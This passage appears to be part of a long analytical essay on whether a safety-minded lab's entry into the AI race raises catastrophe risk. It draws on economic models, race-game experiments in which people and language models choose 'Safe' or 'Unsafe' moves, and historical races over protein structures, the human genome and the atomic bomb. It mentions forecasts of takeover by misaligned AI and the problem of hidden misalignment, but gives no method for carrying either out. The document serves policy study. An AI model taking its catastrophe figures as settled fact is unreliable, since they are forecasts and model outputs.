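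He also recalculates everything for a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The value of a month in the three-lab race drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, and the hurdle for racing labs falls from 33 to about 7 times the hurdle under a common rule. With two labs, the same formulas give a risk of 15 or 16 percent, depending on how one counts each lab's danger. A third lab would add 9 or 10 percentage points, about half as much as in the main scenario but a larger proportional increase.

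### Two firms and a rising safety line

Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done. Each picks a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a full race. The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below that level. When it is above, both firms face a common hazard that can grow with the gap. This is purely state hazard, so it continues during a pause.

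The results depend on how the hazard compares with what firms gain from speed. In one of the paper's sets of numbers, safety advances at half the top speed, and a firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own capability and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's. A firm that races gains half a unit of capability per period over one that keeps level with safety. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster than if neither did, by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If only one races, its profit grows faster by 0.5 × 2, or 1. Suppose for simplicity that the hazard jumps to a constant level once capability is above the safety line.

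| Hazard above the line | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing, and also pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms would rather race together than keep to the safety line together, and each can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race whatever the other does. When the hazard is above 1, a firm that is ahead gains by holding back briefly even if it expects its rival to race forever, so it is not an equilibrium for both firms to race forever.

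The middle region resembles the trap that many people think the labs are in. Both firms would prefer to pace, but one firm can't bring that about just by slowing down. In the paper's example, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down gets 0.3396 by waiting for it to catch up and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. Against a rival that would pace once the two were level, waiting would be the better choice. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. Those remarks fit the middle region, though they are also easy to make when nobody can guarantee that every competitor would pause.

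Faster safety progress favours pacing. If the safety line rose at 0.6 of top speed instead of 0.5, the two boundaries would drop to 0.4 and 0.8, and a hazard of 0.9 would no longer allow perpetual racing. A careful lab that did enough useful safety research might therefore shift the race from one pattern to another, a larger effect than the modest gains in Gan's model. This is an extrapolation from Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can't be used to test it because the safety line rises at a fixed rate that firms can't change.

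Who wins doesn't affect the risk here either, because the hazard depends only on how far the frontier is above the safety line, and a system of a given capability is equally dangerous whichever firm built it. The winner-identity effect is therefore absent by assumption. Critics of entry can use the model to show how a rival changes the pace, but they can't use it to show that a careful lab's win is worthless. The model rules out a careful lab building a safer system, and a defender of entry would dispute that assumption first.

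### From one firm to two, and to more

It is hard to infer the effects of entry from a model that always has two firms. *Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, comes closer to modeling entry because it compares two firms with one. In its model, the only danger is step hazard. A firm that stops developing creates no further danger and keeps earning from what it has already built, but it can never restart.

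Fudenberg and Koh find that when two firms can see each other stop, the frontier goes at least as far as a single firm would take it. It goes no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop and leave it with the lead. Adding the second firm makes no difference if a rival's strength doesn't change the percentage by which a firm's profit grows when it advances.

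In the leading example, firms split a prize according to their relative capability, so a rival does matter. A firm tied with one rival has half of the prize still to win, and a firm tied with two rivals has two thirds. According to the paper, its argument for the upper limit extends to more firms. In its formula, the highest hazard that tied firms will accept is proportional to the share of the prize each has yet to win. A third firm therefore raises that limit by a third, a fourth by an eighth and a fifth by about a fifteenth. A newcomer does less of this kind of damage in a crowded field than in a race between two firms.

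### What hidden progress changes

In the models so far, each firm immediately sees what its rival is doing, but real labs use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a lag between development and deployment. During the lag, the rival can't see the new capability, which produces neither profit nor danger until it is deployed. A firm that secretly abandons the safe pace can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps some of that lead even if the rival then races too.

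If the hazard is low enough, firms race whatever the lag, and if it is high enough, they can pace at any lag. In between, firms can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag, which is very sensitive to the hazard. With the numbers used above, the maximum is about 0.61 periods when the hazard is 0.9, but only about 0.09 periods when it is 0.6. A firm could therefore benefit from letting outsiders report on its internal models. Fudenberg and Koh mention evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, working inside the labs.

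This model makes a stronger case for openness than the one-shot models, in which learning that a rival is close can lead a team to drop its precautions. Here, each firm keeps to the safe pace because it knows its rival would notice if it didn't.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends on trust as well as information, because each firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. Better monitoring can then make things worse for a while, because a firm that will quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

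This means a careful lab's character matters somewhat even in a model where its systems are no safer than anyone else's, since rivals can stop more readily when they expect it to stop too. But its entry doesn't make the existing labs more trustworthy, and if they already distrust each other, that distrust keeps them racing.

### The lab that believes it is safer

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan models the last moment of the race, when two players must each decide whether to deploy advanced AI or let the other go first. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe, and it wins a prize worth V while the other player gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster and both players lose D.

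Because a disaster harms both players equally, D cancels, and a player prefers to go first once πV exceeds I. Suppose the cost is 1, the harm from a disaster is 10, and the system has a 60 percent chance of being safe. Then each player will deploy once the prize is worth about 1.7, although deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than about 8.3.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a standoff, a side that holds its fire keeps the peace, so the worse a war would be, the more willing it is to wait. In his model of an AI race, waiting doesn't prevent the disaster, because the other player will deploy. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* respond to danger as the nuclear powers do, because a leader that pauses can keep the frontier safe for a time. Whether fear slows a race depends largely on whether a lab can expect holding back to change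 the outcome.

What Tan calls the Saviour's Trap appears when a player thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Going first now seems to reduce the chance of disaster for everybody, and the value of that reduction, D × (π_self − π_rival), lowers the prize at which the player will deploy to

(I − D × (π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the player believes that its rival's system is only 50 percent likely to be safe. The reduction in risk is then worth 10 × 0.1, or 1, which cancels the cost, so the player will deploy even if the prize is worthless. If the disaster were a thousand times as bad as the cost, a modest ratio for the end of civilization, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. The labs that fear disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they believe their own systems are safer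 than their rivals'.

This version of Tan's model is the only one in this section in which the chance of catastrophe depends on who wins. The first deployment also ends the game, so a careful winner replaces a careless one, as the case for entry requires. But the difference in safety exists in the player's beliefs, and the model includes no test of whether those beliefs are true.

Tan concludes that the effect raises the overall risk, but his equations show only that the careful lab will deploy for a smaller prize. If that lab is right about how much safer its system is, and its rival was about to deploy anyway, going first cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 40 percent. The harm comes from deploying earlier than the rival would have, because in Tan's model more time on safety research makes a safe system more likely. Suppose that research removes risk at a rate of 0.2 a year, and that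 the careful lab's system is always four fifths as likely to fail as its rival's would be on the same date. The careful lab can then deploy up to about 1.1 years before its rival would have without raising the chance of disaster. If its system is only a tenth less likely to fail, the limit is about half a year.

A lab's belief that it is safer than its rival may also be wrong, or both labs may hold it. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who have each justified speed partly by the danger of leaving the field to somebody worse. If two labs each think they are the safer one, both will deploy for a smaller prize, and at most one of them is right. If they are in fact equally safe and each deploys a year sooner for this reason, they gain nothing from going first and lose a year of research. At the same rate of learning, losing that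 year raises a 50 percent chance of disaster to 61 percent.

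## Experiments with people and language models in race games

Formal models have to assume how labs react to a rival. Two experiments from 2026 put players into a simple race and recorded how they reacted, first with people and then with language models.

### The rules of the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, the two players choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move advances the company 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races average nine rounds and players can't know in advance when theirs will end.

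The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied companies get 50 each. Players also earn a little in every round. If both choose Safe, each gets 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Within a single round, a player always earns more by choosing Unsafe.

When the race ends, the winner can suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The same rule applies to tied companies, but a company that loses the race faces no such risk, however often it chose Unsafe.

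Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44 percent of them South African. Everyone who finished received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. The prize for winning the race was worth £2.

### How people responded to the danger

Theory predicted that the maximum risk would matter a great deal. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studied a similar race among simulated players who imitate whoever earns more. If the prize outweighs everything else and Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, Unsafe play takes over whenever the risk is below about 78 percent, even though everyone would do better playing Safe once it is above 33 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the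 version of this theory for the human experiment.

| Maximum setback risk | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People were much more careful than predicted when the danger was low and much more reckless when it was high. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything. The simulation fits the data better when its players imitate one another less reliably, but it then explains less of what people did.

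Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction before collecting data that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. People who avoided risk in a separate gambling task weren't more careful in the race either. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and that group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

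### Ahead, level and behind

The researchers then looked for other explanations in unplanned analyses. The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of what a player did next, and position in the race also seemed to matter. The researchers reported these effects as changes in the odds of an Unsafe move. The next table converts them into rates, assuming a player would choose Unsafe half the time when level with the rival and both have just chosen Safe.

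| Situation | Chance of choosing Unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 43% | 36–50% |
| Level | 50% (assumed) | – |
| One step behind | 57% | 50–64% |
| Level, but the rival has just chosen Unsafe | 65% | 56–73% |

A player who plays Safe against an Unsafe rival falls one step behind after two rounds. By these estimates, a single Unsafe move by the rival has about as much effect as being two steps behind.

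The evidence about position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). It is also clear only after both players have chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler analysis, which assumes position has the same effect after every pair of moves, shows no reliable effect in either direction.

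Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the players in front include many who were reckless from the start. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, according to Pham and colleagues. This selection effect could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because players weren't randomly assigned to positions.

The copying effect is more robust, though it also shrinks under a different analysis. Some pairs played Unsafe more often than others throughout, which can look like copying. When the researchers accounted for each pair's overall tendency to play Unsafe, the effect of a rival's Unsafe move fell by about half and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

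The game is also a poor test of whether players who are far behind give up. Participants could not quit and had to keep choosing between Safe and Unsafe, and the analysis assumed that every extra step behind has the same effect, so it would probably have missed a player who stopped trying.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent.

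GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but individual people varied widely. Some participants almost always played Safe and others almost always Unsafe, while each model kept to a fairly narrow range. When the researchers sorted all the races by their sequence of moves, human players appeared in all eleven common patterns and Claude Opus 5 in two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every low-risk decision and almost never when the risk was high, so at those two extremes it was closer to the theory's predictions than people were.

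The language models also reacted to different things than people did. For people, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted their next choice. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the companies carried 44 percent and the rival's last move only 4 percent. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the maximum risk, which people largely ignored once it exceeded 10 percent.

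This behavior may not reflect much strategy. When the researchers quizzed another model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the rules, it recalled them 97 percent of the time. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and correctly calculated expected earnings 17 percent of the time. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised a model's rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are therefore poor evidence of how the people who run AI labs would behave.

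### More companies in the race

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using two of the models. The percentages are shares of Unsafe moves.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 54 percent of the time against one rival and much more often against two. The third company may not have caused that increase, because the two-company races came from a separate run and the researchers had no matched version to compare. Each figure also comes from only 30 races.

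Adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies in a round share a fixed benefit of 4 points, and each company that plays Safe has 1 point deducted. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point with two companies, a third of a point with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. Playing Safe therefore earns less as the number of companies grows, whether or not the race is any closer.

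Position mattered for one of the two models. The next table covers races whose prompts did not describe the executives' attitude to risk, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Position before the move | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Leading or tied for the lead | 19.7% (17.7–21.8) | 83.6% (81.8–85.3) |
| In the middle | 30.4% (27.7–33.3) | 84.8% (81.9–87.2) |
| Last | 33.1% (26.6–40.4) | 86.5% (82.5–89.7) |

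The intervals are too narrow because they treat every decision in a race as independent. GPT-5-nano's pattern is still notable, because reckless players tend to end up in front, which should push the figures the other way. That tendency may have outweighed the pattern in races with risk-seeking executives, where GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

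### Contests for a fixed prize

Economists use a simpler game to study how hard people compete. In the standard contest, each player puts in effort and wins a prize with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. If n identical players compete for a prize worth 1, each should put in (n − 1)/n². The table adds the diversion share δ, measured here in effort.

| Players | Effort by each | Total effort | δ when the last one joins |
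|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | – |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

When a newcomer enters, everyone else tries a little less, but total effort still rises, as in Loury's patent race. If effort turns directly into speed, a careful entrant in the central case of the simple race could have up to 0.63 times the incumbents' risk as the third lab and up to 0.84 times as the fifth.

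Seeing one another's effort may matter as much as the number of players. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) calculates a total effort of 0.9 for ten players who move at once, and slightly more for four players who move in turn, each seeing the effort of those before them. AI labs that watch one another's releases are somewhere between these two cases.

People in contest experiments usually spend more than theory predicts, according to *Contests with sequential moves* (2024). In that paper's experiment, the excess shrank over the rounds, and in the last five it was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the contest. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), the same pairs competed for 20 periods and put in more than the equilibrium effort of 13 to 15 units, though the excess was smaller when the rival stayed within that range.

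Overspending doesn't by itself change the case for or against entry. If everyone spends 30 percent too much whether there are two players or three, δ stays the same. The case would change if the excess grew when another player joined, but neither experiment varied the number of players. In *Contests with sequential moves*, total effort also fell when players moved in more stages, although theory predicted it would rise. The values of δ in the table are therefore only a rough guide to how incumbents would respond.

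Effort in these contests also differs from recklessness, and theorists such as Armstrong and Polborn disagree about whether extra teams make a race more reckless.

### What an entrant can change without winning

In the race game with human players, a player's choices could make their opponent more reckless even if the player went on to lose. If an entrant races hard and incumbents copy it, the winner is more dangerous than it would have been otherwise.

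Copying can also help a careful entrant, because players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. This gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, at least when rivals can see each other's choices.

In the game, an entrant that always plays Safe still adds some danger, but far less than one that races. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a company with no rival would win the prize without a single Unsafe move. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to stay half a step ahead to the end, and it carries a 10 percent chance of a setback. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from always playing Safe and tying. If both players choose Unsafe throughout, they tie, and each has a 90 percent chance of a setback.

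No participant played against a rival known to be careful, so this describes what the payoffs reward, not what people did. Everyone had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show how much recklessness the rival's presence caused. Chance alone decided when the race ended, so Unsafe play never brought the finish forward. The results are therefore evidence about race tightening but not about earlier arrival.

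An AI catastrophe would also harm the labs that lost the race. Han and colleagues found that sharing setbacks among the racers did not change their theoretical results, but their simulated players care only about their own earnings. Real people might be more careful if their mistakes would hurt others, or less careful if a rival's mistake could ruin them anyway. A £2 prize is also tiny compared with what a real lab has at stake.

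### Testing the winner-identity effect

A direct test would need a disaster that hits every player and a race that players can end sooner. Suppose the first company to take ten steps wins, and each of its Unsafe moves raises the chance that everyone in the group loses all their earnings. To represent safety research, that chance would also fall a little with each round that passes before the finish. Researchers could then assign people at random to four kinds of group:

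- two ordinary players
- three ordinary players
- two ordinary players and a third who is paid only if there is no disaster
- the same three, with the ordinary players told how the third is paid

The first kind gives the chance of disaster without an entrant. The third gives the remaining quantities in the break-even condition, which are how often the careful player wins and how dangerous the race is when it does and when it doesn't. Comparing the second and third kinds would show whether a careful third player is better than an ordinary one, but not whether it is better than no third player. The fourth would test the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals slow down when they believe a competitor is committed to safety.

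A careful player will tend to win the races in which its rivals were slow, and those rivals may have been unusually careful too. To account for this, the researchers could let the other players finish before announcing the winner, then compare the danger of the systems built in the same race.

The careful player in this design is careful because of how it is paid, but a founder who promises to be careful may be under the same commercial pressure as everyone else. Another version could pay all three players by the same rule, ask one to pledge in advance to play Safe, and count how often it keeps the pledge after falling behind.

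To detect a fall in the chance of disaster from 20 to 15 percent by counting disasters, the researchers would need about 900 groups of each kind. They could instead calculate each race's exact chance of disaster from the moves. They would then need about 250 groups of each kind if that chance typically varied by 20 percentage points from race to race. The human experiment had 172 pairs in its main analysis.

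## Speed and quality when rivals enter scientific races

Scientists who race each other risk jobs, grants and prizes, far more than the few pounds at stake in a laboratory game. In most fields nobody can measure afterwards how much rushing harmed a team's work. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is an exception because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records when each team did its work and how good the result is.

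### Racing to solve protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined 20,434 protein structures, each the first released for its protein. To find each structure, a team grew a crystal of the protein, fired X-rays at it, and built a model of its atoms from the pattern the rays made. Improving the crystal and refining the model both take time, so a team that hurries should end up with a worse structure.

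The archive grades every structure on the same measures, which include the resolution of the X-ray data (similar to resolution in a photograph), how well the model predicts a tenth of the data that the team set aside, and how many angles in the protein's backbone are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these grades itself, so teams cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined the three measures into one index. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the often long and difficult work of growing a crystal.

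Competition was harder to measure. The study counted a structure as contested if a second team deposited nearly the same protein before the first team's version came out. About 8 percent of the structures from university and company labs met this test. The test misses rivals who gave up early, as well as feared rivals who didn't exist.

Most of their evidence therefore compares important proteins with unimportant ones. They used facts known in advance, such as a protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would earn. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this prediction with those at the 10th. The important proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be contested. Teams finished their structures two and a half months, or 11 percent, sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell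 curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

### Other explanations for the lower quality

When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which strongly predicts quality, the quality gap between important and unimportant proteins shrank by only about 10 percent, so difficulty seems to explain little of it. The same scientist also did worse work on important proteins than on unimportant ones, so the gap probably isn't explained by careless scientists choosing famous problems.

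Their best test uses structural genomics consortia, which governments and other funders pay to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. The consortia care less about being first, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, against 83 percent for other labs. If important proteins were simply harder to solve, the quality of the consortia's structures should fall as steeply with importance as that of other labs' structures. It fell less than half as steeply, and the consortia spent slightly longer on important proteins. The table's second row shows the other labs' pattern minus the consortia's. The third row uses the fact that human proteins attract more rivals than those of other species, though they are no more complex.

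| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Important proteins against unimportant ones | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, minus the consortia's pattern | 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins against other species' | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |
| Contested structures against the rest | 5 months shorter | no reliable difference |

Hill and Stein attribute the small direct estimates in the bottom row to noise, since whether a rival turned up is a poor guide to how much competition a team expected. But simple noise should shrink the estimates for time and quality in the same proportion. For the same change in competition, the direct estimate for time is about 12 times smaller than the one from human proteins, while the direct estimate for quality is about 390 times smaller. Perhaps two teams tend to finish together when a protein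 crystallizes easily, and easy crystals also give good structures. That would hide a real loss of quality, but we can't tell from the data whether this happens.

A survey experiment avoids this problem. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told half of them that a rival was very unlikely and the other half that a rival was almost certain. The 309 who answered planned to spend 17 months on the project without a rival and 11 months with one. When they expected a rival, they planned 3.4 percent fewer of six kinds of checks, such as repeating the key experiments. The two most substantial checks fell by 5 to 10 percent. So the scientists expected to save about a third of their time while dropping few checks, presumably by setting other work aside or doing each check less thoroughly. The projects were imaginary, and about a tenth of the people contacted replied.

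### How much of the loss later teams repaired

Other teams often solved the important proteins again. Their later versions closed 75 percent of the gap between the quality of the first structures and the quality Hill and Stein estimate labs would have reached if they had behaved like the consortia.

On average, 3.1 years passed before anyone improved on a structure, and 4.1 years before the best version appeared. Competition therefore gave scientists a rough structure a few months early, but those who needed a good one often waited years. These include drug designers, who generally need a resolution that about 35 percent of the first structures from ordinary labs don't reach.

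Redoing the work was also expensive, since a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. The range is wide because they can't tell exactly which repeat experiments were done to fix earlier structures. Some of the improvement may come from better equipment, which would have helped later teams even if the first ones had taken their time.

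### Celera and the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international consortium, was largely alone in sequencing human DNA from 1990 until 1998, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera Genomics, would finish in three years, four years ahead of the public project. Celera planned to break the whole genome into fragments and have computers reassemble them, a method that scientists had used on bacteria but never on a genome nearly as large.

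Scientists on the public project insisted that Celera was no challenge to them, because it would produce at best a rough draft with many holes. Within months, they promised a rough draft of their own, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. They also moved up their deadline for the finished sequence, which would have its gaps closed and its errors corrected.

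| When | Public project's date for a draft | Public project's date for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before Celera | no draft planned | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | end of 2001 | end of 2003 |
| Early 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Actual | June 2000 | April 2003 |

People still disagree about how much of this Celera caused. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*, the project's leaders credited the efficiency of their pilot phase, while some researchers credited the race. A management study from the IBM Center for The Business of Government supports both views. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, was already trying to speed up a project he thought was falling behind, and he dramatically changed its scientific and organizational strategy after Celera appeared. The public project also asked for more money. In the simple race, the incumbent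 was adding resources in response to the entrant, so the diversion share δ is negative.

The dates give a rough value for δ. If Celera caused the whole two-year gain, it sped up the public project by 40 percent, from a seven-year plan to a five-year one. Celera's three-year plan implied a speed about 2.3 times the public project's original one. Dividing 0.4 by 2.3 gives a δ of about −0.17, close to the −0.2 to −0.3 from Gan's model of AI labs. If the pilot phase caused the gain instead, δ is near zero. If Celera was slower than it claimed, δ is more negative, because the public project sped up by the same amount in response to a slower rival.

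Celera may well have been slower on its own. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* argued that Celera's assembly depended on the public project's maps, though the institute was one of that project's laboratories and so was not neutral. The two sides were still arguing in 2004. Genome Biology's *Celera defends human sequence* (2004) reported that scientists associated with Celera's sequence had published a new assessment of its quality in response to papers by members of the public project.

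### What Celera's entry did to quality and control

The race to sequence the human genome changed the order of the public project's work more than its final standard. The team produced a rough draft first, and when the two sides published their drafts in February 2001, the public project had covered 94 percent of the genome and finished 35 percent. According to the Sanger Institute, only the public project was doing the finishing. It declared the work complete in April 2003, although about 8 percent of the genome was too repetitive for the methods of the time, and researchers did not fill those gaps until 2022. The public project had promised a finished sequence before it had a competitor, and a race for the draft alone would have given nobody a reason to do the slower work of finishing.

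The public scientists most feared losing control of the data. In 1996 they had agreed on the Bermuda Principles, under which laboratories released raw sequence data on the internet immediately and did not seek patents. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of these rules, describes Celera's plan to sell database subscriptions, release data every three months and patent genes. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes Venter's reply to critics that quarterly release was "a lot closer to nightly than it is to never".

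By the public scientists' standard, Celera was a worse winner than the more careful incumbents. Its entry had a harmful winner-identity effect because it raised the chance that a private owner would control the sequence first, and the incumbents raced to limit that harm. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* suggests that the new plan's provision for sequencing gene-rich regions early may have been meant to keep them from ending up only in private hands. The race ended in 2000 with a negotiated tie. The public sequence stayed free for everyone, and Celera never held the only copy.

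Many people judged the result a success. A New York Times article, summarized in California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*, called the competition "enormously beneficial overall". This view, like Loury's model, treats earlier arrival as a benefit, since patients and scientists gain from having the genome sooner.

### The atomic bomb and the rival that was far behind

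Fear of a worse winner also drew scientists into building the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later joined the American project were refugees from Nazi Europe. Their fear was reasonable, since German chemists had recently discovered nuclear fission.

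The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first turned out to be wrong. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and it left the research to small groups that never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans achieved one that December. Late in 1944, Allied investigators learned from papers captured in Strasbourg how far behind the Germans were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos at about that time because the reason he had joined no longer existed, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely followed an American design, which its spies had obtained.

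The case shows why a rival's true position sets the size of the winner-identity effect. Suppose that a careful entrant is certain to finish first if it joins, and that its success does a fraction k of the harm that the rival's would do. Let r be the chance that the rival would have succeeded if the entrant had stayed out. Staying out then leads to r times the harm of a rival's win, and joining leads to k times that harm. Joining is better only if

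k < r

If the scientists of 1939 thought Germany had an even chance of building a bomb, an American bomb had to be less than half as harmful as a German one to justify the project. If Germany's real chance was 5 percent, the American bomb had to be less than a twentieth as harmful. The difference in harm between the two bombs is the same in both cases, but a German bomb was less likely in the second.

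A high win probability is misleading when the rival is weak. A weak rival brings p, the entrant's chance of winning, close to 1, which makes entry look worthwhile, but it also lowers q0, the risk if the entrant stays out.

Joining looks much better if the entrant would stop on learning that the rival was far behind. It would then finish only when the rival was a real threat, and the expected harm would be r × k, which is less than r for any k below 1. This assumes that the entrant learns the truth in time and that its work hasn't already helped someone else. Neither was true of the American bomb project. It learned that its rival was far behind only when the bomb was nearly ready, and it continued anyway. Meanwhile, Soviet spies were copying the design.

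Outsiders also find it hard to tell where a rival stands. During the genome race, both sides announced within a month of each other that they had sequenced a billion base pairs, and Smaglik reported in *A Billion Base Pairs, Times Two* that it was still difficult to say which was ahead. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein put the chance of a rival at 57 percent even for a project of middling importance, but Hill and Stein could identify a rival for only about 8 percent of real structures. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they fit the idea that scientists often hurry because of competitors who don't exist.

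### What carries over to AI

The tendency to hurry is probably general. Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and collected 8,237 answers in all. In every field, people planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. The number of checks is a poor guide to the risk from an AI system. But if an entrant led the incumbents to take 3.4 percent more risk at any given date, an entrant a quarter as fast as the incumbents would need a relative risk below about 0.36 in the central case of the simple race, instead of 0.50. The survey compared almost no chance of a rival with a near-certain one. AI labs already have several competitors, so one more should matter less.

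Other differences could give AI labs more reason to rush than biologists have. The penalty for coming second in structural biology is modest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. Their model predicts more rushing when the winner's reward is larger compared with the runner-up's. If the first lab to build a decisive AI system could take nearly everything, the incentive to rush would be far stronger than in biology.

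The consortia give some support to the case for a careful entrant, because they show that groups with a different mission can do more careful work in the same field. But rivals contested only 3 percent of their structures, and their funding did not depend on being first, so they resemble a cautious public project more than a company. The study doesn't show whether the consortia made other labs more careful or more hurried.

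To prevent races, structural biologists once had a custom that when a team announced it had grown a crystal, other teams usually let it solve the structure without competition. Hill and Stein think such a rule could work where starting a project depends on luck and doing it well depends on patience. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. An agreement among AI labs to let a leader finish its safety work without competition would face similar pressure, and its members would also have to trust the leader with the result.

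The largest difference is that scientists could correct their mistakes. The archive's grades showed which protein structures were poor, and other teams replaced many of them. Scientists left gaps in the genome until 2003, and some until 2022, without much harm to anyone. Redoing the work more carefully would not undo an AI catastrophe, so AI has no counterpart to the 75 percent that later biologists recovered. No archive grades AI systems for hidden misalignment, so a lab might also not know which of its rushed systems needed replacing.

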